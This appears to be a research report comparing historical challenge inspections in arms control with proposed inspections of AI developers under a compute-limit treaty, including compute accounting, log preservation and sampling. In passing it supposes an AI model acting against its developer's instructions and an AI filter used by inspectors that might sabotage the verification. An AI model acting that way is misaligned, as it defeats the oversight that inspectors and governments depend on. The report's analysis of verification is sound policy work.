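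The matter then went to the Security Council. According to a UN account of the dispute, the Council voted 13 to none on 11 May, with China and Pakistan abstaining. The resolution called on North Korea to comply but did not get inspectors into the two sites. North Korea suspended its withdrawal that June, left the treaty in 2003 and tested a nuclear device in 2006. Its later weapons make the suspicions of 1993 look well founded, but they do not show what was in the two sites at the time.

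A challenge inspection would start with less independent evidence than the IAEA had in North Korea, but it would run to a stricter timetable. The OPCW would usually have only the requesting state's word for the suspicion, whereas the IAEA had its own laboratory results. North Korea avoided giving a clear answer for more than two months before the formal request, but the Chemical Weapons Convention's 108-hour limit would make such evasion an obvious breach within days. Like the IAEA, the OPCW would then have a finding to send to a Security Council that might not agree on what to do.

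### European armies and inspection by quota

Short-notice inspections became routine in Europe. The Stockholm Document, which 35 states adopted in September 1986, required them to announce large military exercises in advance. A state that doubted another's compliance could request an inspection, which the other could not refuse. The receiving state had to reply within 24 hours and admit up to four inspectors within 36 hours of the request. The inspectors then had 48 hours to inspect from the ground, the air or both, though the host could keep them out of sensitive places.

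No state had to accept more than three inspections a year, or more than one a year from the same country. The United States carried out the first in August 1987, at a Soviet exercise near Minsk, and both sides in the Cold War were soon inspecting each other regularly. These inspections legally resembled challenge inspections because the requests were based on doubt about compliance, but in practice governments made them without a crisis and without much evidence that anything was wrong.

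The quota probably helped a great deal. A government loses any inspections it has not used by the end of December, so it has a reason to request them that involves no accusation. The host knows this and can receive the inspectors without admitting that anyone has a case against it. A quota also reassures the host that it will not face endless requests.

The 1990 Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe used quotas on a larger scale. It limited tanks, artillery and other heavy weapons, and the number of inspections a country had to accept depended on how many military units and sites it declared. Inspectors have carried out thousands of inspections under the treaty, mostly at declared sites, where the host could not refuse them. A smaller quota covered challenge inspections elsewhere. The host could refuse these, but then had to give all reasonable assurance that the area contained no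 weapons limited by the treaty.

This rule resembles the duty to demonstrate compliance, except that the assurance could replace the inspection altogether. The European rule was also easier to accept because the inspectors were looking for large weapons and had no need to enter a room whose only door was too narrow for a tank. Nerve agent can be stored in a room with a door of any size, so a chemical inspection cannot protect secrets by exempting rooms with narrow doors.

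Under a quota, a country that has received all its inspections by spring need not accept another until January, even if a serious suspicion arises in June. A treaty could combine a quota of inspections that need no accusation with an unlimited right to request inspections on suspicion, though states might then leave that right unused for the same reasons as before.

The European record also partly reflects when governments adopted these measures, as the Cold War was ending and they wanted to show good faith. Russia suspended its participation in the conventional forces treaty in 2007 and withdrew in 2023. Despite years of routine inspections, the arrangement did not survive a collapse in political relations.

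Nuclear inspections offer some independent support for the idea that inspections on suspicion are used more when the political bar is lower. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, notes that the IAEA investigates suspect sites much more often in countries that have accepted an Additional Protocol, a later agreement that widens the agency's access. According to Baker, the political bar to such inspections is much lower in these countries than under the older agreements, under which the IAEA had to rely on special inspections like the one North Korea refused.

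### The biological visits of 1991–1994

The arrangement between Britain, the United States and Russia began when Vladimir Pasechnik, who had directed research at a secret Soviet biological weapons facility, defected to Britain in 1989. The British and US governments confronted Mikhail Gorbachev with Pasechnik's information, and Gorbachev invited them to visit the organisation where Pasechnik had worked. David Kelly's *The Trilateral Agreement* (2002) gives an unusually direct account because Kelly, a British microbiologist, took part in all the visits.

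The British and American team visited four Soviet institutes in January 1991, after long negotiations that had given the authorities time to clean up and prepare cover stories. At Obolensk, the authorities closed the plague laboratories and some test chambers, citing quarantine rules that Kelly considers spurious. At Pasechnik's old institute in Leningrad, they said that milling machines were for grinding salt. A Soviet team visited four American sites that December.

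In September 1992 the three governments formalized the visits. Russia agreed to accept visits to any non-military biological site at any time, subject to the protection of commercial secrets. The visiting side had to state its concern and give 24 hours' notice. Later rules introduced managed access and limited sampling and recording. The agreement had several features of a challenge inspection, but it also provided for visits in all three countries, in batches of four.

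The batches caused problems almost immediately. Two of the Russian sites chosen for 1993 and 1994 were on the same grounds as other suspicious organisations, which Russia would let the visitors see only if they gave up visits elsewhere. A challenge inspection would avoid this problem, because the requesting state could include the neighbouring organisations in the perimeter it requested.

Despite these restrictions, the visitors to Pokrov, Berdsk and Omutninsk found production halls hardened against attack, chambers for testing aerosols and space for weapon-filling lines. Kelly concludes that the visits supported the Western intelligence but provided no "smoking gun". A government can apparently spend months cleaning up a large programme and still leave revealing buildings behind. But the visitors knew what to look for largely because defectors had told them, and inspectors without that help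 might have accepted more of the explanations they were given.

The visits to Russia were also one of the few real tests of managed access. Kelly writes that it failed because it needs a high level of cooperation. When visitors did not believe the host's explanation of what lay behind a restriction, the restriction made them more suspicious. The same methods had worked for honest hosts in the British practice inspections, but the visits to Russia suggest that they do little to reassure inspectors who already have good reason to think the host is lying.

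In February and March 1994, Russian teams made their return visits to two sites owned by the drug company Pfizer, in Indiana and Connecticut, an American government animal disease centre, and Evans Medical, a private company in Liverpool. The Indiana site had been a weapons plant during the Second World War, and the Russians found only derelict equipment from the 1940s.

Pfizer worried so much about its commercial secrets that it admitted the Russians only after Vice-President Al Gore intervened personally. Kelly thinks the visits were unlikely to harm the company's business. The reaction to them did more damage, because it alarmed the whole American pharmaceutical industry. Kelly counts the industry's hostility among the reasons the United States rejected a proposed inspection agreement for biological weapons in July 2001.

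Evans Medical had a much easier time. Russia suspected it of making anthrax, but it had only packaged a vaccine for British troops. Advisers from the British Foreign Office and Ministry of Defence helped the company handle the Russian requests, and Kelly reports that it comfortably demonstrated that it had never done prohibited work. Innocence, a simple explanation and expert help all worked in the company's favour, but the visit is still an example of a private company meeting something like the duty to demonstrate compliance.

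Reciprocity kept the process going at first, because Russian officials could present the process at home as an exchange between equals. Reciprocity also moved attention away from the Soviet programme and let Russia make counter-accusations. The exchange became lopsided in 1994, when Britain and the United States gave confidential accounts of their old weapons programmes and Russia at first gave none. Russia's later presentation fell well short of what the two countries expected. Russia also never admitted them to its military biological sites, where they thought the core of the Soviet programme was.

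No meetings took place after the senior diplomats met in October 1995, and a letter from the Russian foreign minister in April 1996 received no answer. The Western governments had other business with Russia that they thought more likely to succeed. Russia faced no formal penalty for keeping its military sites closed, but it lost the chance to clear itself.

### How the cases compare

| Arrangement | Who could start an inspection | How often it happened | Private sites | What followed refusal or obstruction |
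| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Iraq, 1991–2003 | UN inspectors, under Security Council orders | Hundreds of inspections | Open to inspectors, like every other site | Sanctions, air strikes and eventually invasion |
| North Korea, 1993 | The IAEA, with its Board's support | One request, which failed | Not involved | A finding of non-compliance and referral to the Security Council |
| Stockholm Document | Any participating state with doubts | Regularly, up to three a year in each country | Not the target | The host had no right to refuse |
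| Conventional forces treaty | Any member, within quotas | Thousands of inspections, mostly at declared sites | Not the main target | The host could refuse a challenge inspection but had to offer assurance |
| Biological visits under the 1992 agreement | Any of the three governments | Eight visits | Three company sites | No formal penalty, and the talks lapsed |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Any State Party | Never | Included, subject to domestic law | The Executive Council would consider the breach |

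The way an inspection is triggered seems to matter mainly because it determines who is held responsible for the accusation. In Iraq and North Korea an international body chose the sites, so no single government had to make a formal accusation. In Europe governments made the requests, but the quota made them much less offensive. Challenge inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention have neither feature, which is consistent with the view that the diplomatic damage from accusing another state partly explains why no State Party has requested one.

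Quotas may help explain why European inspections were frequent, but those inspections also dealt with large military equipment and took place while relations were improving, so it is impossible to tell from this record how much the quotas contributed. A treaty with similar quotas might get far fewer requests if it covered small, easily hidden items and its members were hostile to each other.

There is much less evidence about private ownership. Pfizer and Evans Medical reacted very differently, but they also differed in their commercial secrets, their governments and the help they received. Their experience still shows that foreign inspectors can enter private sites at short notice, and that a company's objections can have political effects long after the inspectors leave.

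Harsher penalties did not reliably lead to a clear answer about compliance. Iraq faced the worst consequences and obstructed inspectors for years. It then admitted them under threat of war and still could not convince its accusers. North Korea and Russia faced much milder consequences and kept their most sensitive sites closed. Penalties can probably secure access when a government believes the threat, but access helps only if the evidence exists and other governments are willing to change their minds.

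In Iraq, North Korea and Russia, the government withheld something important and suspicion outlasted the inspections. Three cases are too few to establish a general rule. Even if they had been drawn at random, finding the pattern in all three would be statistically compatible, at the usual 95% level, with exceptions in as many as 63% of cases. They are also not a random sample, because they are famous for having gone badly. A dispute that a government settled quietly by opening a building would attract far less attention.

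Even a few cases this different from one another can disprove a claim that something always happens. Iraq disproves the claim that a state which fails to account for its weapons must still have them, and Evans Medical disproves the claim that a private company cannot satisfy hostile inspectors. But the cases cannot show how likely a future accused state is to be guilty or to cooperate. Those odds depend on how hard it would be for an innocent state to produce the evidence, what it would lose by doing so, and how much the inspectors already know.

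## Applying the procedure to an accused AI developer

No treaty in force caps the computing power that a developer may use to train an AI model, so no government has been formally accused of exceeding such a cap. Researchers have proposed such treaties, several of which borrow from the Chemical Weapons Convention. Most of the proposals focus on training, in which a developer adjusts the billions of numbers inside a model, called its weights, until the model performs well. Training a leading model occupies thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. Researchers measure this work in floating-point operations (FLOP), or single steps of arithmetic, and a treaty could ban any training run that takes more than a set number.

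### What researchers have proposed

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) describes ten ways to detect a forbidden training run or data centre. Inspectors at a data centre could compare the chips with a declared inventory, read the chips' activity logs and look for signs of tampering. At a developer's offices, they could review code and interview staff. The options include challenge inspections like those of the OPCW. But Wasil and colleagues think data centre inspections would probably reveal a forbidden run only if the chips kept some form of activity log. Without logs, inspectors could not tell what the chips had been used for.

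Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, argue that physical access can often make up for monitoring technology that is not ready. They also describe "compute accounting", which would give an accused developer a way to demonstrate compliance. A data centre's operator keeps a registry of what its chips do, lets a verifier check it, and shows that the unexplained chip-hours (one chip working for one hour) are too few for a violation. The verifier could re-run part of the declared work in a data centre that both sides trust, though Scher and Thiergart say this would be difficult.

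*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) compares verification to a tax audit. Licences and limits built into chips would prevent most violations, and inspections and reviews of computing logs would be used afterwards to look for the rest. The paper names the Chemical Weapons Convention as one of its models.

Two papers from 2026 broadly agree that inspectors could start now. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) rates on-site inspection as established but invasive. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) also considers it deployable, but cites an earlier study by Brundage and colleagues that puts short-notice inspections in a top level of auditing "not yet technically and organizationally feasible". That level also includes destructive testing of chips and continuous monitoring to catch active deception.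 Inspectors could probably enter a building and count chips today, but catching a developer that had prepared for them is much harder.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher et al., 2025) contains the draft agreement that borrows most fully from the chemical treaty. The paper defines superintelligence as AI that can plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. The draft bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and provides for challenge inspections.

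| Feature | Chemical Weapons Convention | Draft treaty of 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ground for an inspection | A State Party's concern about a breach | "Credible information" about dangerous AI activities |
| Executive Council's role | The inspection proceeds unless 31 of 41 members vote to stop it | The inspection needs consensus in a Council that initially consists of the United States and China |
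| Deadline for access | 108 hours after the inspectors reach the point of entry | 24 hours after the Council calls for the inspection |
| Choice of inspectors | The Director-General chooses the team | The requesting and inspected states must both approve the team |
| Yearly limit | None | 20 inspections in each state's territory |
| Duty to demonstrate compliance | Every reasonable effort | None in the clause on challenge inspections |

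Scher and colleagues present this clause as modelled on the chemical treaty, but it reverses that treaty's voting rule. Either the United States or China could block any inspection, including one on its own territory. Excluding the two parties to a dispute from the vote, as the chemical treaty does, would not solve this, because nobody would be left to vote in a dispute between those two members. For inspections to proceed by default, an AI treaty would need a larger Council. The obvious defence of the draft is that neither power would join without a veto, and Scher and colleagues do expect strong states to join only if it suits their interests.

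The yearly limit would probably not encourage requests the way the European quotas seem to have, because no state would have its own allotment of inspections to use up. China and the United States would also still have to agree to each inspection.

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) suggests international search warrants, perhaps approved by an international judge whom the host country has accepted. Inspectors could carry them out at short notice, as in the chemical treaty's challenge inspections. A judge might make a request less political and would presumably want evidence, whereas Article IX requires only a concern.

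These proposals are only partly independent of one another. Scher, who works at the California-based Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wrote or co-wrote three of them. Al Ramiah and colleagues took most of their mechanisms from Scher and Thiergart. Agreement across the proposals that inspections are worth having is therefore weak evidence that governments would find them workable.

### Political promises in 2026

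Governments and companies made several promises about AI in late 2026, but none is known to let one state trigger an inspection of a developer in another. The best known is the Paris Call of 9 November, which the French presidency published as *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026). It gives a government that suspects a developer in another country no right to send anyone there. The Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine governments and nine companies as signatories. Developers promised to support evaluation by independent experts "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". Governments promised safe channels for whistleblowers, and all signatories agreed to share information about serious incidents.

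Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the Paris Call, but the United States did not, so their own government has made no commitment under the declaration to check them. China did not sign either. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* that the French group CeSIA complained that the declaration could not be enforced. That criticism is plainly right about inspectors' access to an accused developer.

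Britain wants the G20 countries to agree a "Manchester Compact" during its presidency in 2027. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (UK Prime Minister's Office, 2026) sets out four guardrails proposed by Andy Burnham, one of which would let independent experts check whether developers are managing risks. The announcement does not mention checks that another state could demand. The AI Security Institute, a British government body, has not yet published the proposed standards, so governments could still add a right to demand them.

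Two other initiatives from September 2026 rely on testing and auditing. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes an appeal by the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission for mandatory testing and possibly an international oversight body. In the United States, six companies accepted independent audits and stronger internal controls under a White House pact. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) reports that the country will keep a self-regulatory approach. An audit can find problems that nobody suspected, but a foreign government with a specific suspicion usually cannot choose what the auditor examines.

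### The distillation accusation

In September 2026 three American security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, accused six Chinese companies of copying the abilities of American models through distillation, or training one model on the outputs of another. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) names DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. It alleges that they extracted billions of tokens, the fragments of text that models process, and that the Chinese government probably knew.

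Distillation is legal in itself, and the agencies call it a legitimate and useful technique. They object to the scale of the campaigns and to the use of intermediaries to get around regional restrictions and terms of use. Breaking a company's terms is a matter between the company and its customer, and the agencies cited no international rule that China had broken. China therefore had no treaty duty to answer, and no international body had the authority to examine either side's evidence. The agencies instead advised American companies to detect suspicious accounts, share intelligence and subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers.

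The agencies date DeepSeek's extraction to between late 2024 and mid-2025, but their list of the models it copied includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025. Either the dates or the list must be wrong. This does not refute the main charge, but a neutral inquiry could have used a clarification request to resolve the discrepancy.

The evidence is also split between the two countries. American companies hold logs of the questions sent from suspicious accounts, and they could invite outside experts to check them, much as Britain invited the OPCW to Salisbury. But intermediaries hide who was behind an account. The best evidence of who was behind it would be the Chinese companies' training data and payment records, which nobody can inspect without the companies' consent or an order from their government. The arrangement also does not help an innocent company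 on the list, which has no recognised body to which it could open its records.

### An alleged training run above the limit

Suppose that many states have joined an AI treaty that copies the Chemical Weapons Convention's rules on challenge inspections, including a 41-member Council, and takes its limit of 10²⁴ FLOP from the 2025 draft. In this hypothetical case, one state alleges that a private developer in another state trained a model with 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP in the first half of the year. Scher and colleagues give the same figure for DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model.

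The developer uses 50,000 chips comparable to Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip that can perform up to 989 trillion operations a second. Assuming the chips achieve 40% of that speed in practice, the alleged run would take about 2.1 million chip-hours, or 88 days on a thousand chips. The developer has 216 million chip-hours over 180 days, so the run would use about 1% of its capacity.

The requesting state might have invoices for undeclared chips or a report from an employee. It might also point to a new model that performs much better than the developer's declared training would explain. That would be weaker evidence, because better training methods can produce the same improvement with less computing.

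The Council's vote on stopping the inspection needs no technical change. Governments that depend on the accused state's AI services could abstain without protecting it. If the inspection instead required the Council's approval, abstentions by those governments, and by governments without AI experts, could block it.

### Preserving records before anyone arrives

The chemical timetable works badly for an accused AI developer because it allows a delay of up to 120 hours after the state receives notice. Exit monitoring cannot protect the evidence during that time, since a developer can delete the record of a training run in minutes and send a copy of the model abroad over the internet. The 2025 draft shortens the delay to 24 hours and lets officials inspect people and vehicles leaving the site. These changes would help stop someone from carrying out chips or disks, but they would not prevent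 deletion.

An AI treaty would need to replace exit monitoring with a duty to preserve records, starting when the inspected state receives the inspection request. The state would order the developer to stop deleting job logs, code histories and saved models, and give the same order to the developer's chip rental company and electricity supplier. If the requesting state asked for clarification first, the duty would have to start then. The draft allows five days for a clarification, and the questioned state could otherwise lose the evidence in that time.

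Even a prompt order could arrive after the records were gone. The treaty could therefore require developers to send the inspectorate a cryptographic fingerprint of their logs every day. A fingerprint is a short code calculated from a file, and it changes if anyone alters the file. It reveals nothing useful about the contents, so sending it would not give away secrets. Inspectors could later tell whether the developer had changed a log since the day it was made, but not whether the log was accurate to begin with or whether the developer had left out a job.

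The treaty would also need to set how long developers must keep records. An honest developer that routinely deleted its logs after 90 days could not answer an accusation about work it had finished 150 days earlier. Iraq was in much the same position after it secretly destroyed its weapons. Scher lists recordkeeping with disclosure on request among 28 possible mechanisms, and it is probably one of the most important for access triggered by an accusation.

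If records disappeared after the preservation order, the state or the developer would have to explain the loss. Under a duty of conduct, a state that carelessly or deliberately allowed the loss would have broken the treaty whether or not the forbidden run took place. The loss would also be some evidence of the run, but the possibility of an accident or ordinary deletion would have to count against that inference.

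### A site that includes rented computers

Part X defines a site by a perimeter on a map, which works poorly for a developer whose staff, code and chips are in different places. In the invented case, the engineers work in the capital, a cloud company stores their code, and some of the chips are in a rented hall in a third country. A perimeter around the engineers' office would contain very little of the evidence.

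The request should therefore identify the developer's computing accounts and stored data as well as its buildings. The cloud company's bills would be particularly useful because they show how many chips the developer rented and for how long, and the developer cannot easily change them without the cloud company's help. But the hall that houses those chips may also hold the data of hundreds of other customers. The Convention's rule that inspectors may not seek clearly unrelated information would have to protect those customers too.

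The hall abroad is under the third country's jurisdiction, so the requesting state would have to make a separate request to that country. The 2025 draft covers the case of a company in one country that employs someone in a second to operate chips in a third, and makes each state responsible for preventing the part of the activity within its own jurisdiction. That settles who is responsible, but inspectors might still have to negotiate with three governments while the preservation period ran.

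If the third country had not joined the treaty, the inspected state could not force that country to admit inspectors. Under a rule like the Chemical Weapons Convention's on military bases abroad, the inspected state would at least have to show that it had done what it could, such as ordering the developer to obtain its own logs from the cloud company.

### Access to code and weights

Managed access should be easier for this accusation than for many others, because inspectors mainly need to know how much computing each job used and whether several jobs belonged to one run. They do not need to understand the developer's methods or see what its customers asked its models. Wasil and colleagues envision this kind of limited access. Inspectors could read code on the developer's premises without taking copies, just as the draft forbids inspectors overseeing declared training runs from removing data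 or storage devices.

The draft is less protective in other ways. For larger declared runs, the developer must hand over checkpoints (saved copies of the weights), including the final model if the inspectorate asks. A sample taken under the chemical treaty reveals something about how a factory makes its product, but a copy of the final weights is the entire product. The draft also requires the inspectorate to give the United States and China everything it receives, unfiltered, including inspection results. This is hard to reconcile with the same article's promise that inspectors will pass on only what is pertinent. A developer in France or Japan might reasonably object to opening its records on those terms.

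Scher describes AI tools that would read a developer's code and report only possible violations to inspectors, without revealing commercial secrets. These tools are similar to the OPCW's blinding software and share its weakness, which is that inspectors who see only the flagged results can't tell which are false. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 job records concern forbidden work, and that the tool flags 90% of those and 1% of the rest. It would flag 90 forbidden jobs and 99 permitted ones, so more than half of the flags would be false.

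Inspectors would also have to trust the filter. Scher mentions that someone might trick it or that it might sabotage the verification. It would be better to use the filter only to choose which records to examine, and then have a few inspectors read those records in the developer's presence.

A state that withholds more access owes more evidence, and this rule carries over best. Nobody can measure how much doubt a closed room leaves in a chemical weapons inspection, but compute accounting provides a rough measure for AI. Suppose the developer refuses to let inspectors examine its work for the defence ministry, and that work used 5% of its capacity. That leaves 10.8 million chip-hours unexplained, enough for five runs of the alleged size.

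The developer would then have to explain those hours another way. It might show that the connections between the chips were too slow for them to train a large model together, which Scher and Thiergart find a promising approach. Or it could let a verifier re-run a few randomly chosen parts of the secret work in a secure data centre and report only whether the results matched.

The developer must account for slightly more than 99% of its chip-hours to rule out the alleged run, and about 99.7% to rule out any run above the treaty limit, which would need about 700,000 chip-hours. These shares depend on the assumed efficiency. At 60% of top speed, the alleged run would take only 1.4 million chip-hours, so the developer would have to account for a larger share. A large developer also has a harder task than a small one, because the same forbidden run is a smaller part of its total.

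### Checking a random sample of the records

No team could examine 216 million chip-hours in a few days, so the inspectors would take a sample. If a fraction f of the records is suspect and the inspectors check n of them at random, the chance that they find at least one suspect record is

1 − (1 − f)^n.

If 1% of the records are suspect, each check has a 99% chance of finding nothing. The chance that 299 checks all find nothing is just under 5%, so the inspectors have a 95% chance of finding at least one suspect record.

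| Share of records that are suspect | Checks for a 95% chance of finding one | Checks for a 99% chance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 59 | 90 |
| 1% | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 |

The archive's size hardly matters as long as it is much larger than the sample. This is a considerable advantage over choosing rooms to inspect in a building, where a small team soon runs out of time.

The inspectors should pick a random chip and a random hour, then check which job was running. Because the alleged run takes up about 1% of all chip-hours, 299 such checks give a 95% chance of finding it. If the inspectors instead sampled from a list of 10,000 jobs in which the run was a single entry, they would have to check 9,500 entries for the same chance.

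The formula also assumes that inspectors recognise every suspect record they check. If they recognise only half, they need 598 checks for the same 95%. They could realistically miss some, since a large run can look like a series of smaller legal ones.

The calculation's most important assumption is that the records are complete. If the developer kept the forbidden run out of its logs, f is zero in the remaining records, and no number of checks would find the run. Suppose a government thinks guilt and innocence equally likely before the inspection. With complete records, 299 clean checks lower the probability of guilt to about 5%. If there is a 30% chance that a guilty developer left the run out of its logs, the same checks lower it only to about 25%.

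The inspectors should therefore spend much of their time checking whether the logs are complete. They can count the chips and compare the total available chip-hours with the total in the logs, where a missing run would show up as chips that were supposedly idle. They can also compare the logs with bills from the cloud company. Electricity use would help less. Wasil and colleagues think it can give a reasonable estimate of a facility's computing but may reveal only large violations. A run that used 1% of the developer's capacity would probably be smaller than the error in the estimate.

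### What the inspectors would report

In its final report, the team would state how many chip-hours it had verified and how many remained unexplained. It would also list what the developer withheld and what it offered instead, and note whether any records had gone missing. Governments would learn more from these details than from a general statement that cooperation was good or poor. The Council would still decide whether there had been a breach.

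The version of the inspection report sent to all member states would have to leave out technical details, because describing an efficient training method could help other developers use it, which might defeat the purpose of the treaty. The Chemical Weapons Convention's practice of circulating a general report and keeping the details in a protected appendix would suit AI well, although most governments would again be unable to check the conclusions.

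An inconclusive report could have more serious consequences under the 2025 draft than under the chemical treaty. The draft lets a state take "Protective Actions" when there is credible evidence that another state is breaking the main rules to build superintelligence. These include cyber sabotage and, as a last resort, military strikes on AI hardware. The draft also presumes that unauthorised development above its limits is meant to produce superintelligence.

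That presumption concerns only the purpose of a proven violation. It does not make missing records proof of a violation, but in a crisis some governments might treat them that way. The draft requires protective actions to be necessary and proportionate, and the Council reviews them, though perhaps only after the damage is done. If gaps in the records could contribute to a decision to attack, the treaty should state explicitly that a failure to demonstrate compliance is not enough to justify an attack.

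### A private company and evidence that can vanish

The treaty would place the duty to demonstrate compliance on the inspected state, but in the invented case the developer holds almost all the evidence. The government could make every reasonable effort and still fail because the company refused to help or a court blocked the search. Under a duty of conduct, the government might have met its obligation, but the accuser still wouldn't know whether the accusation was true. States would therefore have to pass laws in advance that let them preserve and open a developer's records quickly, on a lower standard of evidence than American law requires for a chemical challenge inspection without consent.

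The company's interests may also differ from the government's. A government might want to clear itself by opening everything, while the company fears for its trade secrets. Or the government might protect an important national company that wants to cooperate. The visits to Pfizer and Evans Medical suggest that expert help from the government can be useful, but unlike an AI developer, neither company had a product that a visitor could copy onto a disk.

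Inspectors at an AI developer could not count on finding traces like those nerve agent leaves in equipment, because a deleted log may leave nothing on the developer's own machines. More durable evidence is likely to be in bills, purchase records and the memories of staff. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets inspectors interview a site's personnel, and Scher recommends the same for AI researchers. Scher also points out that researchers usually write down their ideas and experiments, so searches can find written evidence.

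This approach works best for large violations. Scher cites a study by Barnett, which found that researchers had developed about half of the innovations behind the models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 with less computing power than eight H100 chips provide. If a treaty banned some kinds of research as well as large training runs, a violation could take place in a small room that no accuser could identify. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) notes that existing work has not assessed how little computing a violation can use before verification becomes infeasible. Below that threshold, states would have the right to inspect after an accusation but would not know where to send inspectors.

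### Allegations about what a model might do

The invented case is about whether the developer carried out a training run and how much computing it used. An inspection is much less suited to the many worries about AI that concern what a model might do in future, such as helping someone make a weapon or acting against its developer's instructions.

Tests can sometimes show that a model has a dangerous ability, because inspectors can watch it perform the task. If the model does not perform the task, the inspectors may have asked in the wrong way. Al Ramiah and colleagues add that tests for known dangers do not cover unknown ones. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), examining the model's inner workings does not yet provide conclusive evidence that all experts would accept.

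A duty to demonstrate that a model will never do harm would therefore be unfair to an innocent developer. An innocent developer would often fail for the same reason as a guilty one, so failure would be weak evidence of guilt. Scher and colleagues avoid this problem by proposing a limit on computing power. They would prefer to limit what a model can do, but argue that nobody can confidently predict that before training.

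A treaty could turn some of these worries into rules about what every developer must do, such as running certain tests before release, reporting the results and keeping certain safeguards in place. If another state then accused a developer of cheating, inspectors could check whether it had run the tests. They could also check whether the model it tested was the one it released by comparing fingerprints of the two sets of weights. The treaty's members, not the inspectors, would remain responsible for whether the rules made anyone safer.

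Limits on computing have an advantage over the chemical ban because whether a training run exceeded 10²⁴ FLOP does not depend on anyone's purpose.

### The case for and against copying the model

The best argument for copying the chemical procedure is that monitoring alone does not settle how to respond to a suspicion. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* recommends a follow-up investigation whenever there is reason to suspect a violation. Under the chemical rules, an investigation starts by default, the accused state is asked for evidence, and its silence is not treated as guilt. An innocent state also has somewhere to take its evidence, which the companies in the distillation dispute lack.

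Doubts about the results and fear of retaliation seem to have discouraged states from requesting challenge inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention. Both concerns would probably be at least as strong between the United States and China over AI, since each has leading developers to protect and could answer a request with one of its own.

Espionage is a harder problem for AI than for chemistry. An honest government would have a strong reason to keep foreign inspectors away from valuable model weights, so a refusal would be weaker evidence of guilt. Accusers might also take the risk seriously, since a request could lead to inspections of their own developers. Filters and secure data centres could reduce the risk, but Scher and Thiergart warn that existing chips may not be secure enough against a capable state.

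An inspection may also come too late. Inspectors who find undeclared nerve agent can watch its destruction, but if they find a forbidden model, nobody can be sure that they have found every copy. The prospect of exposure might still deter the training run, but only if developers expect other states to request inspections, and the record under the Chemical Weapons Convention gives them little reason to expect that.

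A challenge procedure seems worth including in an AI treaty as a backup to routine monitoring, but a poor choice as the main safeguard. Unless inspectors already had chip inventories and daily fingerprints, they would not know what should be in the records and would depend on whatever the developer chose to show them. The 2025 draft provides much of this routine monitoring, including registers of chips that states must update at least every 90 days. However, it also gives the United States and China a veto, which is the part most likely to make the challenge procedure useless.

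Governments and developers could test much of this before negotiating a treaty. Wasil and colleagues call for exercises in which one team tries to hide a violation and another tries to find it. Organisers could plant a mock forbidden run in the records of volunteer developers, then count how often inspectors found the run and how often they accused an innocent developer. The practice chemical inspections seem to have lacked such a planted violation, which would be fairly easy to create with computer records.
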